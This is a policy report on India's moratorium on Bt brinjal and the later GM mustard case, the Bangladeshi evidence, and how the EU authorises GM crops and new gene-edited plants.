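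Ramesh also argued that India lacked an independent regulator with its own laboratories, although the government had been planning a biotechnology authority for almost six years. He worried about Monsanto, which owned 26% of Mahyco. The university varieties might have eased that concern, but he questioned the terms on which one of the universities had received the technology.

Experience with cotton also contributed to the halt. The director of the Central Institute for Cotton Research supported the technology, but told Ramesh that Mahyco's plan for a 5% refuge relied on simplistic assumptions. He wanted a government laboratory to measure the borer's susceptibility first, because the only data came from Mahyco.

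Finally, Ramesh saw "no over-riding urgency" to introduce what he called the world's first GM vegetable, although the second committee's report mentions GM potatoes that people had already eaten abroad. His point about urgency was stronger, since brinjal was not scarce, but it did not account for the burden on farmers who were spraying heavily. He answered that farmers in Andhra Pradesh were growing crops on about two million acres without chemical pesticides.

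Ramesh considered a compromise suggested by M. Vijayan, the president of the Indian National Science Academy, to release the crop in limited areas with labels. He replied that nobody could keep it within those areas or enforce labelling in India's markets. G. Padmanabhan, a biochemist who favoured release, proposed approving GM crops for a fixed period and reassessing them before renewal, much as GEAC had done with the first Bt cotton. Ramesh called Padmanabhan's wider plan for a new regulator necessary but slow, and did not consider a fixed-term approval for brinjal.

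### Did he have the power to overrule GEAC?

The legal basis for the moratorium was weak. GEAC's authority comes from the 1989 rules on GM organisms. According to BioSpectrum's *The curious case of Bt brinjal* (2010), GM medicines go to the drug controller after GEAC approves them, but GEAC has the last word on crops. The magazine accused Ramesh of making himself a "super regulator". Venkatesan notes that anyone who objected to a GEAC decision could appeal to a separate committee, so opponents had a legal route that did not involve the minister. *Decision on Bt-Brinjal* (Economic and Political Weekly, 2010) called the halt a departure from procedure, with a "tenuous" legal basis that left it open to reversal.

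In April 2010 the MP Manish Tewari asked whether the government could overrule the regulator, and under which law. Ramesh named no law in his written reply, in Lok Sabha's *GM Foods* (2010). He could have relied on the Environment (Protection) Act, which allows the central government to give binding directions to any authority. Instead he pointed out that GEAC had itself asked for the government's view. This was his best argument, but a committee that the law empowers to decide cannot necessarily pass the decision to someone else.

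In *Gene Campaign & Anr. v. Union of India & Ors* (2024), the Supreme Court of India divided on a similar question. GEAC had recommended a GM mustard in October 2022, and the ministry had accepted the recommendation a week later. Justice B. V. Nagarathna held that the rule on GEAC approvals gives the ministry no part in the decision, and that its intervention undermined the process. By that reasoning, Ramesh could not have blocked the brinjal either. Justice Sanjay Karol upheld the mustard approval and wrote that allowing or refusing a GM crop is clearly a matter for the government. The two judges referred the case to the Chief Justice for a new bench.

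### Politics or a failure of nerve?

The Indian Express editorial *Enviro-caliphate* (2010) treated the halt as an attack on an institution that was just becoming independent. It argued that anyone can always demand more, and more independent, research, and that Ramesh had not explained why the existing research fell short. Ramesh was certainly under pressure. Protesters mobbed him on the stage at Hyderabad, though he told reporters afterwards that the ministry was under no pressure from any group, according to Business Standard's *Decision on Bt brinjal after Feb 10*. Bhargava and others had also written to the prime minister and to Sonia Gandhi, the Congress party president, as Deccan Herald's *Centre cannot stomach Bt brinjal* reported.

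But several of the questions before Ramesh were not scientific. BioSpectrum counted 19 scientists, ten civil servants, a lawyer and an economist among GEAC's 31 members. They had no mandate to decide how much control over seed a foreign company should have, or whether to release a crop that the main growing states did not want. GEAC acknowledged this when it asked the government for a final view. An elected minister was a proper person to answer such questions, and Ramesh did so in public and in writing. The editorial is more persuasive on toxicity, where he set aside his own experts, though the medical research council supported him.

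The weakness of the decision is that the minister combined political and scientific questions by making the end of the halt depend on scientific studies. If he had refused the crop on political grounds, a later government could have changed its mind on the same grounds.

### The condition for lifting the halt

The moratorium was to last until independent studies had established the crop's long-term safety "to the satisfaction of both the public and professionals". Ramesh added that the halt was a rejection for the time being and in no way a conditional acceptance.

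He did not assign the studies to a laboratory or give them a budget. He expected GEAC to draw up new tests with Swaminathan, Bhargava and others, but GEAC had just accepted a report that called further studies unnecessary. Swaminathan had proposed that two public institutes study chronic effects. One was the National Institute of Nutrition, whose director had sat on the second committee and had found Mahyco's toxicity data satisfactory. The other was the food laboratory that had declined to test the flavour.

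Swaminathan compared the study he wanted to the research that linked smoking to lung cancer. That research followed people who had smoked for years, but nobody could eat Bt brinjal for years unless the government released it. Bhargava made a more practical proposal, telling Deccan Herald that toxicity tests should last for the animal's whole life. Ramesh did not write that or any other specific test into the condition.

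Ramesh also did not say who would judge the results. The professionals already disagreed, and the public had no way to declare itself satisfied. He also reworded the condition for ending the halt. Later in the same decision, he wrote that it would last until public trust was established. In April 2010 he told parliament that it would last until the concerns of the public, campaigners, scientists and state governments had all received an adequate answer. Mahyco could have paid for every study its critics had requested and still not have met either condition.

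The moratorium set no deadline and, unlike the first Bt cotton approval, had no expiry date to force a review. Ramesh wrote that there should be no "hurry or rush". In March 2010 MPs asked whether he would set up an independent body to test the crop, and when it would report. He answered that GEAC would draw up new test protocols and that the question of timing did not arise (Lok Sabha, *Bt. Brinjal*, 2010). Eight months later GEAC was still asking experts whether Bt brinjal needed further studies (Lok Sabha, *Farming of Bt. Brinjal*, 2010).

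## What did the Bt brinjal moratorium cost, and did it produce new evidence?

Jairam Ramesh halted Bt brinjal until independent studies showed it was safe, but his ministry first sought more opinions. In March 2010 it asked six national academies of science, medicine, agriculture and engineering for a report on GM crops, and they recommended a limited release of Bt brinjal. Ramesh rejected the advice. He said it did not reflect the views of the wider scientific community and that no state wanted the halt lifted, according to a newspaper story in GMWatch's *No question of lifting moratorium on Bt brinjal*.

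### What happened to the studies

GEAC met outside experts on 27 April 2011, more than 14 months into the moratorium, to discuss which further tests the crop needed. The minutes appear in the Lok Sabha Committee on Agriculture's *Cultivation of Genetically Modified Food Crops* (2012). Officials had sorted the objections from the public meetings under 34 headings. Experiments could address some of these, such as toxicity, but not others, such as multinationals' ownership of the technology.

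Most of the experts thought the existing safety studies were adequate. They argued that Cry1Ac breaks down within 20 seconds in acid, that it does not bind to the corresponding proteins in people, and that Indian farmers had fed Bt cottonseed to cattle for years without a confirmed case of harm. They added that the foreign critics had analysed the 2009 expert report but brought no new data. The experts also worried about the insecticides that farmers sprayed on brinjal just before harvest, some of which India had banned or restricted.

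P. M. Bhargava, who had dissented in 2009, wanted 39 further studies and a separate meeting to go through them. Other members replied that India should not invent its own "Utopian protocols", because farmers would bear the cost. Officials from the government's department of traditional medicine asked for a chemical comparison of Bt and ordinary brinjal, since some remedies use related plants. The director of the National Institute of Nutrition offered to follow this up once the officials told him which varieties and ingredients mattered.

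Several members saw a gap in the plan for managing resistance. The borer lives only on brinjal, so other crops could not serve as a refuge, and the members called Mahyco's 5% refuge "grossly insufficient". They proposed that the Central Institute for Cotton Research use its models to work out a better strategy immediately before release, so nobody needed to do that work as long as there was no release.

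The biochemist G. Padmanabhan proposed a compromise that many of the experts supported. Selected farmers would grow the crop under supervision. If the government insisted, scientists would meanwhile measure the plant's alkaloids (natural toxins) and feed it to animals for 180 days, twice as long as in any earlier feeding test. Padmanabhan thought the tests were needed only to show that GEAC was willing to do more than necessary. Bhargava opposed the plan outright.

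The meeting had another weakness, which campaigners pointed out beforehand. Chauhan (2011) reported in *New Bt brinjal panel has conflict of interest* that seven of the 16 experts on the panel had played a part in the original approval. The chairman asked each expert for half a page of recommendations within a week and promised a second meeting.

In November 2011 Jayanthi Natarajan, Ramesh's successor, told parliament that without a consensus the final decision might take from a couple of months to several years (Ministry of Environment and Forests, *Moratorium on G.M. Crop*, 2011). She repeated the answer almost word for word in March 2013 (BioSpectrum India, 2013). That August an MP asked whether the government would carry out laboratory tests and field studies. Natarajan replied that there was no proposal to lift the moratorium for that purpose (Ministry of Environment and Forests, *Commercial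 Cultivation of GM Crop*, 2013). But the moratorium covered only commercial release, and further studies were the condition for ending it.

In July 2019 the government was still telling parliament that it had not approved GM brinjal "for want of additional data/studies", according to the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change's *Genetically Modified Crops* (2019). No minister named a completed safety study, a laboratory working on one or a budget in any of these replies. When MPs asked about testing in August 2011, Natarajan listed only the kinds of test that Mahyco had already commissioned, such as the 90-day rat study.

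India did add some economic evidence. Days after the moratorium began, Governance Now's *Socio-economic impact study for Bt brinjal not done* (2010) reported that there was no study of the need for the crop and its likely effect on farmers, although an earlier committee had recommended one. By April 2011 GEAC was circulating an assessment of the expected economic benefits. The assessment did not cover toxicity or wild relatives, the subjects on which Ramesh had asked for evidence.

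The moratorium applied only to Mahyco's event EE-1, and in May 2020 GEAC approved field trials of a different Bt brinjal, developed by the public National Institute for Plant Biotechnology. In August an industry body was still urging the government to let the trials start, according to Agriculture Post. Such trials also need the host state's consent, and Kerala's government had earlier blocked a trial of another GM crop by objecting to it.

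### The same event in Bangladesh

Bangladesh approved EE-1 in 2013. The Bangladesh Agricultural Research Institute, a public body, bred it into four brinjal varieties and gave seedlings to 20 farmers in 2014. By 2018, 20,695 farmers were growing the varieties on 2,975 hectares, according to *Transgenic and genome-edited fruits*, an average of about a seventh of a hectare each. Public agencies supplied the seed free or almost free.

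The best evidence on farmers' results comes from a randomised trial that Akhter Ahmed, John Hoddinott and colleagues at the International Food Policy Research Institute and Cornell University published in 2021 as *The Impacts of GM Foods*. The trial covered about 1,200 farmers in 200 villages in north-western Bangladesh during the 2017–18 season. Half the villages, chosen at random, received a Bt variety, and the rest received an ordinary one. Random assignment removes the selection bias that affected the Indian cotton surveys.

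Yields on the Bt farms were 51% higher, a result that *Impact of genetically modified Brinjal (Bt brinjal) on farmers' income and production* also cites. The farmers sprayed less often, the toxicity of what they sprayed fell by as much as 76%, and net revenue rose by 128%. Among farmers who already had chronic symptoms consistent with pesticide poisoning, those who grew Bt brinjal were 11.5 percentage points less likely to report a symptom. Farmers knew which seed they had, so they may have looked after the Bt plants better. The US Agency for International Development funded the trial and had also supported the crop's development.

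The crop does well in experimental plots because the borer rarely infests it. *Bt eggplant (Solanum melongena L.) in Bangladesh* describes two years of trials in which the borer infested at most 2.3% of the Bt fruit. Even with weekly spraying, it infested up to 45.5% of the fruit on the same varieties without the gene. The Bt plots still yielded most when researchers sprayed them against whiteflies, thrips and mites, which the Bt protein does not kill.

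Farm surveys also found gains, but of very different sizes. Scientists at the public institute compared 505 Bt growers with 350 other farmers in 2016–17. The Bt growers had net returns of $2,151 per hectare, against $357 for the others, and spent 61% less on pesticide. *Transgenic and genome-edited fruits* gives a gain of only $616–704 per hectare for 2018. Shelton, Sarwer and colleagues surveyed five districts in 2019 and found 19.6% higher yield and 21.7% higher revenue (*Impact of Bt Brinjal Cultivation in the Market Value Chain*, 2020). The first survey was unpublished work by the institute that had bred the varieties, according to *Bt Eggplant Project in Bangladesh*, and Shelton and several co-authors worked on the project that supports the crop. Their estimate is still among the lowest, so bias does not explain the spread. Differences in pest numbers and in how much the other farmers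 sprayed probably explain more of it.

Opponents disputed the early results. UBINIG, a Bangladeshi policy group that campaigns against the crop, reported that many of the first 20 plots had failed. Later surveys make general failure unlikely, but they support a complaint about supervision. Haque and Saha (2020), in *Biosafety Measures, Socio-Economic Impacts and Challenges of Bt-brinjal Cultivation in Bangladesh*, interviewed 101 growers and found that only 52% kept the border of ordinary plants and 60% had received biosafety training. Produce carries no labels in the open markets where they sell, and about half of the growers told buyers that their brinjal was Bt.

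Scientists tested borers from several districts and found them still susceptible to Cry1Ac. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because 2,975 hectares of Bt brinjal is too small an area to put much pressure on the insect to evolve resistance.

The results for pest control and spraying should carry over to India well, since the event and the insect are the same and the farms are similarly small. The economic results carry over less well because Bangladeshi growers paid almost nothing for seed, whereas Mahyco intended to sell hybrids in India. The ten local varieties that two Indian universities had bred would have been closer to the Bangladeshi case. The Bangladeshi studies do not resolve Ramesh's other questions. They did not track the health of people who ate the crop, and four varieties on a small area cannot show whether Bt seed would displace thousands of local ones.

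### What the delay cost India

An Indian study summarised by ThePrint estimated that Bt brinjal would bring annual benefits of Rs 5.77 billion (roughly $125 million at 2010 exchange rates) if farmers grew it on 15% of the country's brinjal land, and Rs 23.87 billion (roughly $520 million) at 60%. The study assumed that Bt brinjal raises yields by 37% and cuts insecticide use by 42%. Its estimates imply a gain of about Rs 73,500 ($1,600) per hectare of Bt brinjal, given a total brinjal area of just over half a million hectares.

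The study's estimate of 119,000 tonnes of extra brinjal at 60% adoption does not fit its other figures and is probably too low. A 37% gain on that much land would add far more than 119,000 tonnes. The estimate also implies a benefit of about Rs 200 for each extra kilogram, many times what farmers received for the vegetable.

The assumed gain per hectare lies within the range of the Bangladeshi surveys but well above the lower estimates. At $616–704 per hectare, 15% adoption would be worth about $50 million a year instead of $125 million. Adoption is even harder to estimate. Fifteen per cent of India's brinjal land is almost 80,000 hectares, about 27 times the area of Bt brinjal that Bangladeshi farmers grew in their fifth year with the crop. But Indian cotton farmers went from almost no Bt seed to over 80% within seven years.

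The annual figure also can't simply be multiplied by the nearly 17 years of the halt. If the borer had adapted as quickly as the pink bollworm did, much of the gain would have disappeared within a decade, and GEAC's own experts thought the planned refuge was too small. Extra supply would also have lowered prices, helping shoppers at farmers' expense. On the other hand, the estimate omits some benefits because it covers only direct economic ones, not the health of people who spray brinjal. The halt probably cost India tens of millions of dollars a year once the crop had spread, but the evidence does not support a precise total. Some farmers planted Bt brinjal without approval, and by 2019 the environment ministry had received complaints about it.

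### From brinjal to mustard

The brinjal decision did not lead to the independent regulator that Ramesh had said India needed. In April 2011 GEAC's chairman told the experts that the system was in transition, because the government was considering a bill to create a Biotechnology Regulatory Authority. The government introduced the bill in 2013, but it lapsed when parliament dissolved the following year. GEAC therefore continued to make the decisions, and the doubts about its independence remained.

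Meanwhile the Supreme Court was hearing petitions that Aruna Rodrigues and the campaign group Gene Campaign had filed before the moratorium. In May 2012 it appointed a Technical Expert Committee to advise on field trials. That October the committee recommended a ten-year moratorium on trials of all Bt food crops (Sreelata 2012, *Scientific Committee Advises Halt To Indian Bt Brinjal Trials*). This went much further than Ramesh's moratorium, which covered one event and did not stop trials. The committee then split and submitted two final reports. In November 2014 environment minister Prakash Javadekar told parliament that neither the government nor the court had banned trials (Koul 2014, *GM Crop field trials not banned*).

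The next food crop to reach GEAC was Dhara Mustard Hybrid-11 (DMH-11), developed at Delhi University by Deepak Pental, who had chaired the first expert committee on Bt brinjal. Mustard flowers mostly fertilise themselves, which makes hybrid seed hard to produce. One added gene, barnase, stops a parent plant from making pollen, and another, barstar, restores fertility in the hybrid. A third, bar, which lets the plants survive a weedkiller, drew much of the opposition.

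GEAC cleared GM mustard in 2017, but the environment ministry held it back and asked for more studies, according to Vajiram & Ravi's *Ban on commercial release of GM crops will be against national interest*. GEAC cleared it again in October 2022, and this time the ministry agreed. The clearance was more carefully designed than the brinjal moratorium. It allowed seed production and testing before any commercial release and required field demonstration studies within two years, according to S&P Global. It was valid for four years from the date of the approval letter, according to Mishra's *GM mustard unsustainable in India, SC told*.

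On 3 November, nine days after the ministry's decision, the Supreme Court told the government not to allow planting until the next hearing. The sowing season had less than two weeks left, according to Mishra, Kumar and Mukherjee. The case was still being heard in May 2023, when a bench left its hearing unfinished because one of its judges was about to retire (Das 2023, *GM Mustard Case*), and a new bench had to start again.

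The two judges of that bench disagreed in July 2024. According to Vajiram & Ravi's *Supreme Court's Split Verdict on Permission for GM Mustard*, Justice Nagarathna held the clearance invalid because eight GEAC members had missed the meeting and no member from the health department had taken part. She also thought the ministry had no part in such decisions. Justice Karol found nothing arbitrary in GEAC's decision and wanted field trials to go ahead under strict safeguards. Bar and Bench reported that both judges said the government must write a national policy on GM crops with the states, and set a target of four months.

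The government missed the target by a wide margin. In March 2025 its lawyer told a new three-judge bench that discussions were under way at the highest level, and the court put off the hearing until April, according to LawChakra's *Supreme Court Delays Hearing on GM Mustard Case Until April 15*. In February 2026 the court had still not ruled, and a panel of ministers was preparing to discuss field trials of the mustard, according to the Economic Times' *Government panel said to review future of key GM food crop*. Unless GEAC renewed it, the four-year clearance expired in October 2026, and the court had kept the crop out of farmers' fields for almost all of that time.

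### India's policy at the end of 2026

Bt cotton is still the only GM crop that Indian farmers may grow, and analysts describe the government as undecided, according to ChinaTechNews' *India a complex market for GM crops with Govt indecisive, say analysts* (2026). Farmers may not plant GM soybeans or canola, but India permits imports of their oil, and in 2023 the government used those imports to defend GM mustard in court, Business Standard reported. Yet The New Indian Express' *India has never allowed import of GM products* (2026) reported that the trade minister, Piyush Goyal, told students in November that India had never allowed imports of GM products and never would.

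The government treats some genome-edited crops more leniently. Genome editing changes a plant's own DNA at a chosen point and need not leave genes from another species in the final plant. In 2022 the environment ministry exempted edited plants without such foreign DNA from GEAC's approval process, and in 2025 the government announced two edited rice varieties from public institutes. At a July 2026 meeting, scientists and seed companies asked for further reform, including approvals with time limits, according to Prokerala's *Roundtable calls for science-based steps to expedite safe adoption* (2026).

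The brinjal decision is only partly to blame for the state of GM crops in India. The court petitions had already been filed in 2004 and 2005, and states could have refused trials without the moratorium. But the ministry repeated Ramesh's approach in 2017, when it responded to a favourable GEAC decision by asking for more studies, and by 2019 it was giving the same reason for withholding both crops. India did not use the moratorium to study the crop's safety, and the decision gave later ministers a way to avoid deciding. Public breeders can now use genome editing to get crops to farmers without going through GEAC.

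## How does the EU authorise GM crops, and why can its governments not agree?

The European Commission, the EU's executive, must accept or refuse every valid application for a GM crop within a reasonable time. EU law does not let it stop a crop by asking for more studies and leaving the question open, as India's environment ministers did with two food crops. National governments vote before the Commission decides, but they almost never reach the majority needed to approve or reject a crop.

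### From dossier to decision

Two laws cover GM crops. Directive 2001/18/EC deals with the release of GM organisms into the environment, including cultivation. Regulation 1829/2003 deals with GM food and animal feed, and a company can also use it to apply for permission to grow a crop that people or animals will eat.

Under the regulation, the company sends a dossier to the authorities of one member state, which pass it to the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA). The dossier contains the company's safety studies and a laboratory method for detecting the event, plus an environmental risk assessment and a monitoring plan if living seeds or plants will enter the EU. EFSA then gives an opinion on whether the product is safe. It must "endeavour" to do so within six months, according to the text of the regulation in *Genetically Modified Food* (2007), but the deadline moves back whenever EFSA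 asks the company for more information.

The Commission turns the opinion into a draft decision and puts it to a standing committee of officials from every member state. A qualified majority in favour normally obliges the Commission to adopt the draft, and a qualified majority against stops it. Anything else counts as "no opinion". Under the EU's general rules for such committees, the Commission cannot then adopt a draft that concerns health or safety. It can take the draft to an appeal committee of national representatives, which votes under the same majority rule and must give its opinion within two months.

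If the appeal committee gives no opinion either, the Commission "may" adopt the draft, but it believes it must either approve or refuse the application. The European Commission's *Reviewing the decision-making process on genetically modified organisms (GMOs)* (2015) explains that GMOs need approval before release, so leaving an application unanswered amounts to banning the product without justification. Before 2011 the Commission had even less choice, because the old rules obliged it to adopt its own draft after a deadlock.

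Under the directive, a company instead applies to one national authority, which writes an assessment report. If no other government objects, that authority can give consent for the whole EU. If one does object, the application goes to EFSA and then to a committee vote.

### Why 19 votes against were not enough

Since November 2014 a qualified majority has meant at least 55% of the member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. The same threshold applies to approving and rejecting, and an abstention counts toward neither.

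In February 2014 ministers voted informally on the American company Pioneer's maize 1507, which makes a Bt protein and survives the weedkiller glufosinate. Five states supported it, 19 opposed it and four abstained. Under the weighted voting system then in force, the opponents had just under 60% of the votes, according to CAP Reform's *GMO decision-making and the potential impact of Brexit* (2017), and they needed about 74% to reject it. On 2014 population figures, today's rule would have given the same result.

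| Position on maize 1507 | States | Share of the 28 states | Share of EU population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against | 19 | 68% | About 53% |
| For | 5 | 18% | About 25% |
| Abstained | 4 | 14% | About 22% |

The opponents easily passed the 55% test but missed the 65% test by about 12 points. Germany, with 16% of the population, abstained. Under today's rule, a German vote against would have been enough to reject the crop. The five supporters were much further from a majority but did not need one, because a deadlock returns the decision to the Commission, whose draft was favourable.

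Such deadlocks are rare in other fields. In 2012 national officials voted 1,946 times in the EU's standing committees, and only 82 votes ended in no opinion. Every vote on GM products ended that way from the time the 2003 regulation took effect until at least 2015.

*Authorising Genetically Engineered Crops*, by Wesseler, Smart and Blum, analysed the votes on 50 GM events between 2003 and 2015. Finland and the Netherlands always voted in favour and Austria always against, while France, Italy, Ireland and Bulgaria abstained in at least 40% of the standing committee's votes. Which state was voting explained the vote far better than any feature of the crop. Wesseler, Smart and Blum found a slight shift towards approval, but thought a majority in favour would require Germany, France and Italy to change their positions together.

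The finding that governments treat all GM crops alike probably goes too far. Few of these votes concerned cultivation, and by the Commission's counts, more states vote for than against in the typical vote on food and feed, whereas more opposed maize 1507 than supported it. The Netherlands opposed it in the informal vote of 2014.

Mühlböck and Tosun (2017), in *How EU member states have tried (and failed) to reach agreement*, found that ministers from countries where the public worried more about GM products were less likely to vote for authorisation. Green ministers tended to vote against, and ministers from farmers' parties followed the interests of their country's farm sector. More evidence from EFSA will not change votes that depend on public concern, party or farming interests.

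### The moratorium and the trade complaint

EU governments disagreed about GM crops before the present rules existed. In 1998 a committee of the EU's then 15 member states approved MON810, a Bt maize from Monsanto, by ten votes to one with four abstentions. From October of that year the EU approved no more GM crops. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would work to suspend new authorisations until the EU had rules for labelling and tracing GM products. Other governments were also reluctant, and applications remained undecided.

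In May 2003 the United States, Canada and Argentina, all large exporters of GM crops, complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO). They challenged the general halt to approvals, the delays to particular products, and the bans that some European governments had placed on crops the EU had already approved. The EU told the WTO panel that there had been no moratorium. It also argued that, even if there had been one, its approval of two products in 2004 showed that the moratorium had ended and the case was pointless.

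The panel reported in September 2006. According to the University of Reading's *WTO News Item, 29 September 2006* (2006), it found a general de facto moratorium from June 1999 to August 2003, when the WTO set up the panel. It ruled that the moratorium had caused "undue delay", which the WTO's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health forbids. It found the same fault in the handling of 24 of the 27 individual products in the complaint. The panel also ruled against all the national bans, because none was based on a proper risk assessment.

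The ruling was much narrower than a finding that Europe's caution was unscientific, though people often cite it as one. ASIL's *The WTO Panel on the EC-Biotech Dispute Releases Its Final Report* (2006) explains that the panel did not rule on whether GM crops are safe or whether the EU's approval system is lawful. The panel also declined to say whether the precautionary principle is a general principle of law. It treated the moratorium as a way of running the approval procedure, not as a health measure in its own right, so it did not ask whether science justified the halt. The national bans were the only measures that failed for lack of a scientific assessment.

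The ruling also had little practical effect. The panel asked the EU to end the moratorium "if, and to the extent that" it still existed, and the EU answered that it had already resumed approvals. Since approvals resumed, the pattern has been that governments deadlock and the Commission authorises the product.

### Imports and cultivation

The EU regularly approves GM crops for import but almost never for cultivation. By 2015 it had authorised a few dozen for food and feed, according to *Commission's GM Review and Reform Proposal* (2015), a legal critique. It had authorised three for cultivation since 1990, and only MON810 was still authorised. Farmers grew this maize on 148,660 hectares in 2013, about 1.5% of the EU's maize land, and 92% of those hectares were in Spain.

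Europe's livestock farmers depend on imported GM feed. In 2013 the EU imported more than 60% of its plant protein, mostly as soybeans and soya meal from countries where nearly all the soya was GM. Buyers paid about €40 more per tonne for non-GM feed on long contracts, and up to €100 more on the spot market. No comparable group of farmers needs to grow GM crops in the EU.

Approval takes years in both the EU and the United States. In a separate 2017 study, Smart, Blum and Wesseler put the average EU approval time between 1996 and 2015 at 1,763 days, or nearly five years, and the American average between 1998 and 2015 at 2,467 days. The two figures measure different things, because the American count includes the years of field trials and the European count starts with the risk assessment. An American approval also allows farmers to grow the crop, which most European approvals do not. Developers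 complain about Europe mainly because they cannot predict whether a crop will ever be grown there.

Maize 1507 shows how long that uncertainty can last. Pioneer applied to have it grown in 2001. EFSA's experts judged it safe in 2005 and repeated that view each time the Commission asked. Pioneer sued the Commission twice for failing to follow the procedure and won both cases, the second in 2013. After the vote of February 2014, the Commission still did not approve the maize and instead asked EFSA to examine new studies of Bt maize. EFSA again found no reason to change its conclusions. In January 2017, more than 15 years after the application, the crop went back to the standing committee, which again gave no opinion.

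The Commission had also lost in court when it did approve a crop. The Amflora potato, from the German company BASF, made starch for industry. Ministers deadlocked over it in 2007, with ten states for, 11 against and six abstaining, and the Commission approved it in 2010. Hungary sued, and in 2013 the EU's General Court annulled the approval because the Commission had obtained a further opinion from EFSA and revised its draft without putting the new version to the national committees. By then BASF had given up selling the potato in Europe.

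The European Parliament has no vote on individual crops. It can object that a draft decision goes beyond the Commission's powers, and the Commission must review the draft but may keep it. Parliament objects often. On 11 February 2026 it voted by 463 to 164, with 21 abstentions, to oppose renewing the import licence of a cotton that tolerates the weedkillers glufosinate and glyphosate. BASF had applied for the renewal in March 2024, and EFSA had found no new hazard in August 2025. The European Parliament's *Resolution on the draft Commission implementing decision renewing the authorisation* (2026) criticises the lack of long-term toxicity studies and of research on combined effects with pesticide residues. It also calls the repeated approvals without a majority a "democratic deficit".

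### Letting governments opt out

In 2010 the Commission proposed letting states ban a GM crop from their own fields even if the EU had authorised it. Nine states had already banned MON810, an authorised crop, under safeguard clauses. These clauses required scientific evidence of a serious risk, and the WTO panel had ruled against several earlier such bans.

The opt-out became law in March 2015 as Directive (EU) 2015/412. A state can now restrict or prohibit cultivation for compelling reasons, such as the character of its farming, that are separate from the health and environmental risks EFSA assesses. This leaves the scientific assessment to EFSA and the political decision to each government, whereas in India Ramesh had combined the two.

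The Commission hoped states would stop voting against crops they no longer had to allow. By January 2017, 19 states had excluded all or part of their territory. In that month's vote on maize 1507, Italy, Lithuania, the Netherlands and Romania moved from opposition to support, and Croatia, Malta and Slovakia moved from opposition to abstention. Sweden moved towards opposition. The totals changed as follows.

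| Vote | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maize 1507, standing committee, 2009 | 6 | 12 | 7 |
| Maize 1507, ministers, 2014 | 5 | 19 | 4 |
| Maize 1507, standing committee, 2017 | 8 | 13 | 7 |

Opposition had weakened, but support was still far below a majority. Alan Matthews concluded in his CAP Reform analysis that the opt-out had only partly fulfilled the Commission's hope. Some governments with an opt-out evidently still did not want to be seen approving a GM crop for other countries.

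In April 2015 the Commission proposed the same national opt-out for GM food and feed, and Parliament rejected it that October. A national ban on imported feed would have been hard to reconcile with the EU's single market, where goods move freely between states. Cultivation bans are easier to apply nationally because each field is in one country.

### A separate route for gene-edited plants

In July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that plants made by new mutation techniques fall under the GMO directive, even if they contain no foreign DNA. Developers of gene-edited crops therefore had to go through the same committees as Monsanto and Pioneer, and had to supply a detection method, which many of them could not do.

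The new rules of June 2026, Regulation (EU) 2026/1388, create two categories for plants whose developers changed the plant's own DNA or inserted DNA from species that breeders could cross with it. Category 1 plants have changes that could also arise in nature or through ordinary breeding. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) turns that idea into limits that a laboratory can check:

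- An edit may replace or insert at most 20 nucleotides, the units of DNA, or delete any number.
- The part of a gene that codes for a protein may carry at most three such edits.
- Inserted or substituted stretches from the breeders' gene pool may be longer, but they must be continuous and must not break up an existing gene, unless the resulting combination already occurs in that pool.
- The whole plant may have at most 20 changes for each copy of its basic set of chromosomes.

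A plant falls into category 2 if it tolerates a weedkiller or makes a known insecticidal substance, however small the genetic change. This would include a gene-edited crop that killed caterpillars the way Bt cotton does.

A developer who wants to sell a category 1 plant sends the genetic data to EFSA, which has 30 working days to say whether the plant meets the criteria. The Commission then has 30 more to draft its decision. Nobody assesses the individual plant's safety at this stage, because the law treats its risks as similar to those of an ordinary new variety. A plant whose composition differs significantly from that of existing food needs a separate assessment as a novel food. Seed bags must carry the label "NGT-1" and a public database will list the plants, but the food needs no GM label. Organic farmers may not use the plants.

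National governments also lose their power to cause a deadlock over these plants. The committee votes by simple majority and only advises the Commission, which must take "utmost account" of its view and then decide. Governments accepted this in a law that needed a qualified majority in the Council, where national ministers meet. They had never agreed on a single GM product under the 2003 regulation, but they could agree on a general rule for plants they regarded as nearly conventional. The European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026) records formal objections from the parliaments of Cyprus and Hungary, which argued that the matter belonged to the member states.

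Category 2 plants, which have more complex changes, still need authorisation under the GMO rules, and states can still ban their cultivation. The regulation eases some requirements. EFSA must give its opinion within six months, or four for some useful traits such as drought tolerance, and can normally extend the limit by no more than six months. An authorisation normally becomes permanent at its first renewal. The final votes work as before, so a category 2 plant can be held up in the same way as maize 1507. Crops with genes from unrelated species, including every existing Bt crop, stay under the old system.

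The regulation took effect on 16 July 2026, but its main provisions start on 17 July 2028, and until then gene-edited plants remain under the GMO rules, according to the European Commission (2026). The Commission plans to adopt the detailed requirements in early 2028, according to its *Implementation Strategy for Regulation (EU) 2026/1388* (2026). Parliament or the Council can veto the act setting the category 1 requirements, and the act for category 2 must pass the same kind of qualified-majority vote that has failed on GM crops.

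### Democratic choice or avoided blame?

A defender of the system can argue that its results match public opinion, since few Europeans wanted GM crops in their fields and the crops are not widely grown. Governments voted largely as their publics would have wished, and Spanish farmers who wanted Bt maize could grow it. By the Commission's own account, many of the objections were not about safety. A government may reasonably care about the kind of farming it supports or who owns the seed, and EFSA has no authority to settle such matters. On this view, the deadlock reflects disagreement among democracies, and the opt-out lets each of them decide for itself.

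This defence is stronger for cultivation than for imports. By 2015, nine states had used safeguard clauses to keep MON810 out of their fields, but only one had used them against GM food or feed, banning three products. Both kinds of ban required evidence of serious risk, so the legal test does not explain the difference. Governments that opposed imports in committee seem to have been content for the Commission to approve them, because their farmers needed the feed.

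Abstention makes this easier. Mühlböck and Tosun call it a softer form of approval, because it helps prevent a majority against the product while letting the minister deny having taken a decision. Jean-Claude Juncker, then Commission president, complained in 2016 that governments that could not agree were forcing the Commission to decide for them, and said "that is not democracy".

But the Commission also avoids responsibility, according to *Commission's GM Review and Reform Proposal*. The 2003 regulation lets it consider "other legitimate factors" besides EFSA's opinion, which the critique says include social and economic effects and the protection of existing farming practices. Yet the Commission had never departed from an EFSA opinion on a GM product. The critique concludes that EFSA, an advisory body, had become the real decision-maker without any law giving it that role. Under EU case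 law, an agency may not hold that kind of discretion unless someone supervises it. Critics also dispute EFSA's independence from industry.

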